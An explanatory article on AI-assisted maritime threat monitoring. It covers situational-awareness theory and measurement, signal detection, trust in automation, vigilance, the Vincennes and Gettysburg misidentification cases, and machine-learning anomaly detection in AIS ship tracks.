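# AI for threat monitoring at sea: what it adds to situational awareness and how human factors limit it

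## What is threat monitoring at sea, and what does situational awareness mean?

Threat monitoring at sea means watching the ships, aircraft and underwater objects in an area and deciding which of them may do harm. Navies do it to protect their own ships and harbours. Coastguards and onshore surveillance centres look for smugglers, illegal fishing boats and, in recent years, ships that damage seabed cables and pipelines. Governments treat this work as part of maritime domain awareness, which also covers safety, trade and the environment. Almost everything watchkeepers see is harmless, including nearly all of the about 70,000 ships that pass through the Danish straits each year.

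Machine learning software, which learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, now does part of the searching, while a person still judges what it finds. This may help people better understand what is happening around them, but it may also make them responsible for mistakes that are hard for them to catch.

### From sensor to decision

A merchant ship that slows down over a seabed cable at night is at first a *contact*, which means anything a sensor has detected but nobody has fully identified. Coastal radar detects the ship every few seconds, and software joins the detections into a *track*, the record of one contact's positions, course and speed over time. Joining them requires some inference, and the software can swap the tracks of two ships that pass close together.

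The next step is classification. A radio broadcast from the same position gives the name of a bulk carrier, and the radar echo is about the right size. Then the *operator*, the person who watches the display and judges contacts (including when supervising an automated system), has to judge intent. The ship has slowed from 11 knots to 6, and engine trouble, bad weather, a wait for a berth and an anchor dragging along the bottom can all look much alike on a display. Finally, somebody calls the ship by radio, sends a helicopter, or decides to leave it alone.

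Every sensor behind that display has gaps. The *Automatic Identification System* (AIS) is a radio system that ships use to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed. International rules require it on all passenger ships and on other ships of 300 gross tonnage or more that sail between countries. AIS gives an operator more information about a ship than any other source, but it is also the easiest to cheat, because it has essentially no security and a crew can switch the transmitter off or send a false position. Radar needs no cooperation from the ship. It sends out radio pulses and times the echoes to locate any object that reflects them well enough, but an echo doesn't identify the ship, and waves produce echoes too.

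A shore station receives AIS broadcasts from up to about 74 kilometres away. Beyond that, some satellites pick up AIS broadcasts and others take radar or optical images. In these images, an analyst may find a *dark vessel*, which is one that another sensor has detected but that matches no AIS broadcast. Each image shows only one moment because the satellite soon moves on. Cameras work at short range and show details that radar does not, such as whether an anchor chain is down. Sonar detects what is under the surface, either by picking up engine noise or by sending out sound and timing the echo.

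Operators on a warship sit in an operations room and may have only minutes to decide. Monitoring from shore is usually slower, and more agencies share it. In Denmark, for example, coastal stations, patrol vessels and helicopters send reports to a national operations centre, which combines them and coordinates sea rescue.

A real case followed much the same steps in a different order. Early on 31 December 2025, the telecom company Elisa detected a fault in a cable between Helsinki and Tallinn, as Oelofse (2025) reported in *Finland seizes vessel suspected of damaging undersea cable*. The Finnish coastguard searched the area with a patrol vessel and a helicopter. It started with three suspect ships, according to The Maritime Executive's *Finland detains general cargo ship suspected of damaging subsea cables*, and settled on the cargo ship Fitburg, which was sailing with its anchor chain visibly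 down. The coastguard ordered the crew to stop and raise the chain, then directed the ship to an anchorage and handed the matter to the police.

Intent took much longer to establish. Investigators and judges spent ten months on a question that an operator might have to answer in minutes. The captain and the boatswain denied guilt and argued that Finland had no jurisdiction because the damage lay outside its territorial waters. gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member* (2026) reports that a Helsinki court jailed both in November 2026 for aggravated sabotage of two cables. The captain got three years and six months and the boatswain two years and ten months, according to Meduza's *Finnish court sentences Russian captain to 3.5 years* (2026).

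*Finland and Estonia cooperate on investigation into damaged telecom cables*, in The Maritime Executive, reported that officials believed the anchor had been down for several hours. The ship dragged it for at least 130 kilometres, according to *Russisk kaptein siktet i Finland for å ha skadet undersjøiske kabler*, in the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad. At ten knots, that distance takes about seven hours. The coastguard began its search only after the cable had failed. If a dragging anchor changes a ship's speed or course enough to show in its track, software monitoring every track at once might have raised the alarm before the cable failed.

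### Endsley's three levels

*Situational awareness* is perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and predicting what it will do next. The definition comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, whose 1995 model is probably the one researchers use most.

In the example of the ship over the cable, the operator at the level of perception knows that there is a contact at this position, that its AIS broadcast identifies it as a bulk carrier, and that its speed fell twenty minutes ago. At the level of comprehension, the operator puts those facts together. The ship is above a cable and no other ship nearby has slowed, so a dragging anchor explains the drop in speed better than weather does. At the level of projection, the operator anticipates that the ship will cross a second cable in forty minutes on its present course, and that the nearest patrol vessel needs an hour to get there.

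Operators can lose any of these. One who is busy with a fishing fleet doesn't notice the drop in speed. Another notices it but blames engine trouble, and a third suspects the anchor but forgets the second cable. An automatic alert about unusual speed would help only the first. Endsley also separates awareness from decision and action, because an operator can understand everything and still choose badly, or have no ship to send.

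### How researchers measure awareness

Researchers cannot observe awareness directly, so they mostly measure it by asking operators questions. The method with the best record is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation at moments the operator cannot predict and asks questions such as which contact has slowed, what lies beneath it, and where it will be in ten minutes. The answers can be marked right or wrong, and the questions can cover all three levels of awareness.

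In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the simulation keeps running while the experimenter asks one question at a time and records how long the operator takes to answer. The operator may look at the display first or put the question off until a quieter moment. In a third technique, the Quantitative Assessment of Situation Awareness (QUASA), operators mark statements about the scene as true or false, during a pause or afterwards, and rate their confidence in each answer. Accuracy and confidence are scored separately. Self-ratings, in which operators score their own awareness on a scale after the trial, take the least effort to collect.

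These methods often disagree. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a 2026 review of fourteen earlier reviews, gives SAGAT a sensitivity of 85.5 per cent: in that share of 152 studies it picked up a difference in awareness that theory predicted. Among the 64 studies that used the technique as intended, the figure was 94 per cent. For SPAM it was 64 per cent. (These percentages assume that the predicted difference was really there, which nobody can check independently, so they are a rough guide.)

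Most studies found no significant correlation between how people rated their own situational awareness and how accurately they answered direct questions. This is probably because people rate their confidence and workload instead, and believe they knew more when the result was good. In one experiment with QUASA, people who rated their awareness higher gave less accurate answers and were more confident in them. An operator's statement that a new tool "improved my awareness" is therefore weak evidence that it did.

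Direct questions have drawbacks too. Reviewers disagree about whether freezing a task to ask them disturbs it, and nobody can freeze a real watch at sea, so SAGAT belongs mainly in simulators. Much of the evidence also comes from other professions. Of the measuring tools that *Measuring Situation Awareness* covers, 68 per cent have been used with healthcare staff, although researchers have tested submariners and other military personnel with direct questions.

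Good performance does not prove good awareness, so counting correct decisions would be simpler but could mislead. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate positive association between awareness and performance. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* (2021) also questions performance-based measures because performance and awareness may be different things.

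Automation can widen the gap between making correct decisions and understanding the situation. Suppose software flags a ship over an undersea cable and the operator presses "accept" without looking at the ship's track. The decision is correct and earns a perfect score, but the operator doesn't know where the ship is heading and has no understanding of the situation to rely on when the software misses the next threat.

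### Counting right and wrong calls

Researchers score performance using signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the middle of the twentieth century. A contact is either a threat or not, and the operator (or the system) either calls it a threat or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. The numbers below come from an invented exercise with 200 contacts, of which 20 are threats, and one detector tested at two alert thresholds.

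| Outcome or rate | Meaning | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Threat, alert | 16 | 18 |
| Miss | Threat, no alert | 4 | 2 |
| False alarm | Harmless, alert | 18 | 36 |
| Correct rejection | Harmless, no alert | 162 | 144 |
| Hit rate | Hits ÷ all threats | 80% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | False alarms ÷ all harmless contacts | 10% | 20% |
| Precision | Hits ÷ all alerts | 47% | 33% |

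Even with a false alarm rate of only 10 per cent, more than half of the detector's alerts are wrong. This is because *precision*, the share of alerts that are correct, depends on the *base rate*, the share of all contacts that are threats. The base rate here is one in ten, and on a real watch it is usually far lower. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because the detector at its high threshold classifies 178 of the 200 contacts correctly, while one that never raised an alert would classify 180 correctly.

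The two columns describe a detector of exactly the same quality. Signal detection theory measures the ability to tell threats from harmless contacts with a quantity called *d′* ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. At the high threshold d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12, and at the low threshold it is 1.28 − (−0.84) = 2.12. Only the willingness to raise an alert has changed, and the two extra hits came with eighteen extra false alarms. The same happens with people. If operators find more threats with an AI tool, they may have become better at telling threats from non-threats or just more willing to report a threat, and we can't tell which from the hit rate alone.

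### What a machine can take over

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, identify four stages of a task that can be automated: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. For the ship over the cable, automated gathering turns a camera towards the contact. Automated analysis joins up the track, detects the drop in speed and calculates when the ship will reach the next cable. At the third stage the system recommends a radio call, and at the fourth it makes the call.

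Each stage can be automated to a different level. The model has a ten-level scale for decisions. At the lowest level, the human gets no help. In the middle, the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the human approves. At the highest level, the computer decides and acts without regard to the human. The *degree of automation* combines stage and level to describe how much of the work, from gathering information to acting, the system does. Many maritime tools work at the second stage. They produce a *cue*, a mark or alert that points the operator to a possible threat, and leave the rest to the operator.

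Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. An operator who used to search now checks what the machine has found, and may find it harder to stay alert. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describe this difficulty as an "automation conundrum", in which the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and step in effectively. This claim is about supervisors in general and doesn't establish how large the effect is on a naval watch.

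### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

*Misuse* is when an operator accepts an automated adviser's advice that is wrong, and *disuse* is when the operator rejects advice that is right. The terms go back to Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 described misuse more broadly as overreliance on automation and disuse as neglect of it.

The standard maritime example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for at least 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, pair this case with an example of disuse in paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley traced disuse largely to false alarms that result from designers setting the threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition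 is. At the low threshold in the table above, two in three alerts are false, so an operator might reasonably start to ignore them.

It helps if operators' trust is *calibrated*, meaning that it matches how reliable the system is in the current conditions. A general instruction to trust the system more would reduce disuse but invite misuse. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. An operator may trust a tool but have no time to use it, or doubt it but follow it anyway under a heavy workload. A questionnaire about trust therefore may not reliably predict what people will do on watch.

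Calibration also has to be fine-grained. Lee and See call how closely trust follows differences in capability *resolution*, and how far it attaches to a particular function or moment rather than the whole system *specificity*. A detector may be excellent with large steel ships in calm water but poor with small wooden boats in a heavy sea. An operator with well-calibrated trust would accept its results for the ships and check them for the boats, which is hard if the display puts the same red box around both.

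## How well do people judge threats at sea without machine learning?

Testing whether an AI tool improves threat monitoring requires knowing how well operators do without it. Navies rarely publish that figure. In *Methods for Mitigating the Vigilance Decrement in an Auditory Sonar Monitoring Task*, Arrabito, Abel and Lam reviewed research on how sonar operators stay alert and found no available data on how well operators detect real targets. The public evidence is mostly laboratory work, much of it with people who have never stood a watch, and investigations of a few disastrous mistakes by crews.

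### A simulated watch with no AI

Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026), in *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, measured unaided performance in a simulated surveillance task at Université Laval in Quebec. They analysed the results of 35 participants, 31 of them students. (They had recruited 39 people but dropped four outliers, all at the low end, so the averages may flatter the group a little.)

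Each scenario lasted 12 minutes and showed 30 contacts on a map. Participants could select a contact to see its features, such as whether its AIS transmitter was on and whether military intelligence had information on it. They then classified the contact by counting its suspicious features. Up to two meant it was friendly, three or four uncertain, and five to seven suspect. Some features changed a third and two-thirds of the way through, so a correct label could become wrong. Participants practised once with the rule in front of them, then applied it from memory in three experimental scenarios.

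On average they classified about 81 per cent of contacts correctly, but they did much better with some classes than others. The table gives the hit rate and precision for each class, as ranges across the three experimental scenarios.

| True class | Hit rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 96–97% | 74–79% |
| Uncertain | 71–83% | 72–86% |
| Suspect | 60–75% | 93–96% |

When participants called a contact suspect, they were nearly always right. But they failed to recognise 25 to 40 per cent of the suspects. They labelled most of these "uncertain", and very rarely confused a suspect with a friendly contact. That makes the misses less serious, since an operator would presumably keep watching an uncertain contact. The "friendly" label is more worrying, because 21 to 26 per cent of the contacts they gave it to were not friendly.

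Schulze and colleagues interpret this lean towards the less threatening label as a cautious strategy, in which people assume the harmless explanation unless the evidence against it is strong. In signal detection theory, this is called setting a high threshold for raising an alarm. That is plausible, but simple slips could produce the same pattern. Someone who overlooks one of five suspicious features, or fails to recheck a contact that has become more suspicious, arrives at "uncertain" without following any strategy. The difference matters for AI because software that counts features reliably would correct the slips without adding false alarms, whereas persuading cautious people to raise more alarms would probably produce more false ones.

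Participants also understood less of the scene than their classifications suggest. After each experimental scenario, they took a version of the true-or-false QUASA test and got 59 to 67 per cent of the answers right, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They were overconfident by 0.08 to 0.14 on a scale where zero means confidence matches accuracy. Some of the errors may be failures of memory, because the questions came only at the end.

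Nobody in this experiment had help from AI. The researchers collected the data as a baseline for later phases with Cognitive Shadow, a tool that learns from experts' decisions and recommends a label. The 81 per cent figure does not show how accurate operators would be on a real watch, where no counting rule gives the right answer and they have to work out which features matter.

### Long watches and rare targets

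The simulation was also shorter than a real watch and had a higher share of suspect contacts. The published percentages imply that roughly a quarter of the contacts were suspect in at least two of the scenarios. A real watch lasts for hours and may contain no threat at all, and both differences make threats harder to detect than in the simulation.

Research on long watches began with British aircrews in the Second World War. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that their radar operators were missing German submarines and that the air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. Operators were missing blips after only about half an hour on watch. Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job, the Clock Test, in which a pointer moved one step every second and occasionally jumped two. Participants watched it for two hours and reported the double jumps, which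 came twelve times each half-hour, between 45 seconds and ten minutes apart. They missed many more after the first 30 minutes. A similar experiment with sounds gave the same result.

Researchers call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. Its size and timing depend on the task. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a 15 per cent fall in detection over 30 minutes of monotonous work, while *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* cites an experiment in which the decline began within five minutes.

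For many years the usual explanation was that bored people become less alert. Arrabito and colleagues favour a newer one, that watching for something rare is hard work that uses up a limited mental capacity. They cite an experiment in which people's ratings of mental demand rose steadily through the watch.

Several features of sonar work ought to make the problem worse. Operators must remember what a target sounds like and compare each new sound with that memory, which takes more effort than comparing two sounds heard together. Often they don't know exactly what the target will sound like, because the sea distorts sound and submarines are built to be quiet. Days or weeks can pass without a target. A watch typically lasts two to three hours on a helicopter and eight to twelve on a ship or submarine, far longer than the half-hour after which the performance of Mackworth's participants began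 to decline. However, performance declines less in listening tasks than in visual ones, and operators can hear a sound while looking elsewhere.

Instructions also affect how many signals people report. In a simulated sonar task that Arrabito and colleagues describe, participants detected a substantially higher percentage of signals when told to report anything that resembled a target than when told to report only what they were certain of. Some signals are therefore missed because people are reluctant to report them, not because they fail to hear them.

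Searchers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if the searchers are fresh and can look for as long as they like. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* separates this problem from the vigilance decrement, which researchers have mostly studied with brief signals. A faint sound on sonar is brief, but a satellite image, like a radiologist's X-ray, stays on the screen until the analyst moves on. In a simulated baggage search described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, researchers cut the share of bags containing a target from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, and the miss rate rose four-fold.

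*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 29 publications, reports that miss rates can rise from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent when targets become rarer and nothing else changes. This happens mainly because searchers demand more evidence before they report a target, not because they become worse at telling targets from other objects. They demand more evidence because "nothing there" has nearly always been the right answer, and false alarms usually fall as misses rise. According to an influential model, searchers may also give up sooner. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that radiologists and airport security officers miss rare targets too, so experience offers little protection.

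None of these experiments tested naval operators, and the effect of rarity could be weaker at sea. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which people grew more reluctant to report rare targets only if they learned after each decision whether it was right. In one, people watching for road hazards showed the effect only with this feedback. An operator who dismisses a smuggler's boat as a fishing boat may never learn of the mistake. It is therefore uncertain how much rarity affects real watches. The vigilance decrement probably does apply, since it was first noticed among military radar operators.

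### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

Expectations can also lower the threshold for calling a contact hostile. A crew that expects an attack needs less evidence and may mistake a harmless aircraft for a threat.

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled Airbus flight from Bandar Abbas, Iran, to Dubai, killing the roughly 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers, displays and missiles. Aegis also recorded its data, so the investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could compare the data with what the crew reported. Their findings are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

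The crew had reasons to expect trouble. Vincennes was in a gunfight with Iranian boats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, and headed towards the ship. Military aircraft also used the airport, Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend. In the previous month, US ships in the area had challenged 150 aircraft by radio. Of these, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners, even though well over a thousand commercial flights crossed the region each week.

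Much depended on *identification friend or foe* (IFF), in which a ship sends out a radio query and equipment on an aircraft answers with a code. Both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III codes, while only military aircraft use Mode II. The captain and his team based their decision on a mix of correct and incorrect reports about these codes and the aircraft's movements.

| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported |
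|---|---|---|
| IFF answer | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to about 12,950 feet at missile launch | Descending in the last minute; 7,800 feet in the ship's later report |
| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | 445 knots in the ship's later report |
| Position | Inside its air corridor, 6 kilometres from the centre line | Away from its route and moving into an attack position |

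The IFF mistake began with the small readout that the identification supervisor used for IFF queries, which did not automatically follow a selected aircraft. After he selected the airliner as it left the airport, the readout kept collecting replies from the area around Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Investigators concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the Mode II code and that the weather that day could have carried the signal unusually far. The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal voice circuit, and another crew member added the label "F-14" to the contact on the large shared screen.

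Equipment does not explain the altitude reports in the same way. The operator who called out a falling altitude had a console that showed it rising. Fogarty suggested that he misread the numbers, or that he gave only distances and listeners took them for altitudes. A Navy medical team offered a psychological explanation called "scenario fulfillment", in which someone already convinced of an attack unconsciously bends new information to fit. (Memory added errors of its own. One crew member's recollection of 7,800 feet matched the altitude of the stricken airliner 33 seconds after the missile hit it.)

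The display made the mistake harder to catch. The large screens could not show altitude as it changed, so an officer had to read it from a small panel of figures on his own console or rely on what others said. The officer who advised the captain on air defence had such a panel in front of him but passed on the reports of a descent without checking it. He later explained that he had no reason to doubt the people who made them.

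Communication failed in several places. The internal voice circuit on Vincennes was overloaded. One officer told the captain that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge it but got no further information. On the nearby frigate Sides, two crew members judged the contact to be a pilgrim flight. They said they told an officer, but he did not recall hearing it. The radio warnings from Vincennes did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for, and the airliner's pilot was probably not listening to the emergency frequency.

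The ship fired about seven minutes after its radar first detected the airliner, and the captain had known of a possible threat for less than four minutes. He was also directing the gunfight, and a jammed gun had forced the ship into a violent turn that threw books and equipment around the operations room.

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the wrong information mattered. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that any one report had determined the decision, because without the F-14 label the contact would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile" and still heading for the ship. All three considered the decision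 to fire reasonable in the circumstances. They were judging an officer of their own armed forces and did not have access to the airliner's flight recorder or other evidence from Iran.

### USS Gettysburg and the F/A-18s

On 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 fighters returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed the first jet after its two crew members ejected. Another passed one or two plane-lengths behind the second jet. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles from the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group that had attacked the ships earlier that night.

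The US Navy published its 152-page investigation a year later with much of the text blacked out, so the public record of this shooting is less complete than the record on Vincennes. This time the equipment was clearly at fault. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser's IFF system had failed intermittently during the deployment. Link 16, a network that ships and aircraft use to share their identities and positions, had also been unreliable. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that it went down for about three hours that evening but came back more than two hours before the shooting. The crew had reduced the cruiser's radar coverage so a helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

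Because of these faults, the jets appeared to the operators as "unknown" instead of "friendly". An operator cannot tell from that label alone whether an aircraft has failed to answer an IFF query or the ship's equipment has failed to process the answer. TWZ quotes a Navy officer who said the IFF software problem affected other ships too. The Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

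A warning could have made up for the misleading display. But the watch changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction, according to The Washington Times (2025). Observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The air defence plan for the night had not reached every unit involved. After the first shot, someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the strike group's battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reports.

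Investigators still blamed the captain's judgement most. They found that he had low situational awareness, that his team could not help him regain it, and that firing was wrong given all the information available to the ship. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators also faulted people throughout the chain of command for failing to voice concerns and relying too much on the ship's technology. Lack of practice probably contributed, since Gettysburg had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists poor joint training, weak cohesion and a failure to challenge mistakes as contributing factors, but does not mention the faulty equipment.

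### What part automation played

Automation contributed to the two shootings in nearly opposite ways. On Vincennes, Aegis tracked the airliner correctly but people passed on different information, and the ship's officers would have done better to rely more on the figures on their consoles. On Gettysburg, the crew assumed that the faulty automated identification was working, when they would have done better to rely on it less. Gettysburg comes close to misuse, but Vincennes fits disuse less neatly, because the officers did not consider the altitude data and reject it. They were busy, and it was easier to take in what a colleague said than to read a number on a small panel.

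Investigators attributed neither mistake to machine learning. Crowe stressed that Aegis in 1988 could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking and left that decision to people. The failures described on Gettysburg involved IFF, data links and conventional software. These cases therefore do not show how accurate a learned classifier would be or how crews would respond to one. They also do not show how often unaided crews misjudge contacts, because investigators study the shootings and not the thousands of contacts that other crews judged correctly.

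## How does machine learning find suspicious behaviour in ship-tracking data?

Software that looks for suspicious ships in AIS data joins millions of separate radio messages into tracks and compares each track with written rules or with normal traffic. It raises an alert when it finds an *anomaly*, meaning behaviour that breaks a rule or differs enough from normal traffic. The operator usually has to decide whether the anomaly is a threat. Ships that send no AIS messages leave no such track, so other sensors have to find them.

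### From messages to tracks

Hage, Schiøtz and colleagues (2026), in *STCAD*, turned a year of AIS messages into tracks. They began with about 6.89 billion messages that Danish stations received in 2024 from 38,026 vessels. Removing positions outside the region and unrealistic values, such as speeds above 30 knots, left 5.38 billion. They then sorted the messages by ship and time and counted a new voyage whenever a ship had sent no messages for two hours. They deleted positions that a ship could have reached only by travelling faster than 40 knots, then filled the gaps between positions with straight lines so that every track had one position every five minutes.

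They also dropped voyages that lasted less than four hours or had fewer than 20 messages. In all, the cleaning reduced the number of tracks from 1.34 million to 453,712. This is reasonable in a study of normal traffic but risky in surveillance, because the discarded data may include what an operator most needs. A sudden jump in position or a long gap in messages may be a radio fault or a deliberate deception, and a smuggler's trip to meet another ship may take less than four hours. A working system should check for these patterns before it cleans the data.

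### Hand-written rules

The simplest detectors apply rules that a person wrote. The settings in this table are invented, but the types of rule are common.

| Rule | Possible setting | A harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Zone entry | Any ship inside a closed area | Avoiding a collision |
| Loitering | Under 3 knots for an hour within 500 metres of a cable | Waiting for a pilot |
| Gap in broadcasts | No message for 30 minutes where reception is good | Transmitter fault |
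| Meeting at sea | Two ships nearly stopped within 200 metres of each other for an hour | Refuelling |

Operators can see at once why a rule raised an alert, and rules need no training data. But as Nguyen, Vadaine and colleagues point out in *GeoTrackNet* (2019), nobody can list every kind of abnormal behaviour in advance. "Fast" and "slow" also mean different things for different ships and places. Gaps in AIS messages are especially hard to interpret far from shore, where a ship that seems to have gone silent may be broadcasting normally. According to *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026), satellites miss many messages because signals collide in busy waters and each satellite is overhead only part of the time.

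### Learning what normal traffic looks like

Learned detectors build a model of past traffic, on the assumption that nearly all of it was normal, and flag whatever fits the model poorly. They therefore don't need a list of bad behaviours.

One approach is route clustering. A system called TREAD groups the places where ships enter an area, leave it or stop, and joins these groups into routes. It then compares each new ship with others on the same route. When Nguyen and colleagues ran TREAD on traffic off Ushant, in Brittany, it flagged a ship making 19 to 20 knots on a route where 10 to 18 was usual. This speed was unusual but probably not suspicious. Route clustering also fails for ships that follow no route. In this test, 13 per cent of cargo ship and tanker tracks matched none, and fishing boats rarely follow routes.

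Density models estimate how common each combination of position, speed and course is. If a shipping lane forks and half the ships turn left and half turn right, a single bell curve fitted to their next positions peaks in the middle. It therefore rates a ship that goes straight ahead as the most normal, even though no ship has ever done so. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this by dividing the values into bins of 0.01 degrees of latitude and longitude, 1 knot of speed and 5 degrees of course. The model can then give high probabilities to the left and right branches and almost none to the space between them.

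Sequence models also take account of what the ship did earlier. A recurrent neural network reads the track one step at a time and carries forward a summary of it. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can weigh all the earlier positions directly. Either can estimate the probability of each possible next position. Using the earlier track helps to detect voyages that are unusual as a whole even though each part is normal. In the Ushant data, a cargo ship left Brest, sailed out to sea and returned. GeoTrackNet, a recurrent model, flagged the voyage when using up to 24 hours of the track but missed it when using only eight.

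An autoencoder compresses a ship's track into a few numbers and then rebuilds the track from them. A large error in the rebuilt track suggests that the original is unusual. An ordinary autoencoder may miss a tanker that is moving like a trawler, because it was trained on many trawler tracks and can rebuild that pattern accurately. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* therefore judges tracks separately for each combination of ship type and reported status, and reports better detection of fishing boats whose status did not fit their movements.

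### Scoring a track

A sequence model gives a probability for each step of a track, given the steps before it. The anomaly score is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole track, which is a sum over its steps:

S = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})]

Here x₁ to x_T are the ship's successive positions, speeds and courses, and T is the number of steps. Less probable steps add more to the score. Long tracks have more steps, so scores can be compared only between tracks of similar length.

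Suppose the score depends only on speed, and ships normally cross a certain cable at 12 knots, with a standard deviation of 1.5 knots. If speeds follow a bell curve, a ship at speed v scores (v − 12)² ÷ (2 × 1.5²), plus a constant that is the same for every ship. A ship at 4 knots is about 5.3 standard deviations below normal, so this step adds about 14.2 to its score relative to a ship at 12 knots. At 6 knots the step would add 8, and at 9 knots only 2.

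The 14.2 depends heavily on the assumption that speeds follow a bell curve, which makes 4 knots about 1.5 million times less likely than 12. Real ships go that slowly more often than the curve predicts. If one ship in 200 crosses at about 4 knots because it is waiting for a pilot, a model that counts ships in one-knot bins would add only about 4 to the score.

The score also depends on whether the model uses the ship's history. If the model scores each speed separately, a ship that stays at 9 knots for seven steps gets 14 points in total, about as many as for one step at 4 knots. A sequence model predicts that a slow ship will stay slow, so most of the score comes from the moment it slows down. This is why GeoTrackNet mainly flagged sudden changes of speed, while TREAD flagged ships that were steadily faster or slower than others. For a ship that begins to drag an anchor, the sudden change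 is probably the more useful sign.

### Setting the threshold

Raising alerts requires a probability threshold, and a single threshold for a whole region works badly. The model assigns high probabilities to normal ships in a busy shipping lane, where it has thousands of similar tracks to learn from, but low probabilities to almost every ship in areas that are quiet or where fishing boats wander. When Nguyen and colleagues applied a single threshold off Ushant, every alert came from areas where the model fitted poorly.

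GeoTrackNet therefore divides the sea into cells and compares each position with others from the same cell. A position counts as unusual if its probability is in the lowest tenth for that cell. One unusual position means little, since a tenth of positions are unusual by definition, so the system looks for stretches of track that contain too many. It calculates the chance of finding that many if each position had an independent one-in-ten chance of being unusual, and multiplies this by the number of possible stretches in the track. The result is the number of such stretches expected by chance alone.

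A 24-hour track with a position every ten minutes has 144 positions and 10,440 possible stretches. Chance would produce about ten stretches of three unusual positions in a row (0.1³ × 10,440), so three in a row should not trigger an alert. It would produce only about 0.01 stretches of six in a row. This calculation assumes that positions are independent, but successive AIS messages from a ship are strongly correlated, as *Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Movement Data* (2025) points out, so long runs of unusual positions may be more common than it suggests.

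With local thresholds, GeoTrackNet flagged 25 cargo ship and tanker tracks in eleven days of traffic in March 2017, and AIS experts called only one of them a false alarm. The experts were judging whether the tracks were unusual, not whether the ships were doing anything wrong. The researchers had also tightened the threshold step by step to remove false detections while keeping true ones, which may have made the result look better than it should. Nobody knew how many abnormal tracks the data contained, so the share that GeoTrackNet detected cannot be calculated.

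Local thresholds have a drawback too, because a truly strange track doesn't stand out where the model gives nearly every ship a low probability. This probably explains why GeoTrackNet failed to report ships that crossed the traffic lanes off Ushant and entered the separation area between them. A zone rule catches these ships easily, so there is good reason to run rules and learned models together.

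Normal behaviour also changes with the season. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on winter traffic. It fitted cargo ships and tankers almost as well in September as in March, but its fit across all vessels was much worse in September, largely because fishing patterns had changed. Detection could also come too late to protect a cable, because GeoTrackNet needs four hours of track before it scores a ship.

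### How well can models predict a ship's position?

Many newer systems forecast where a ship will be and flag an anomaly when its reported position is far from the forecast. Researchers have moved from Kalman filters, which update a simple motion model with each new report, to recurrent networks and then transformers. Published forecast errors have fallen, but *Protocol before progress* (Raisi and Nazarzehi Had, 2026) shows that much of the improvement comes from how researchers run the tests.

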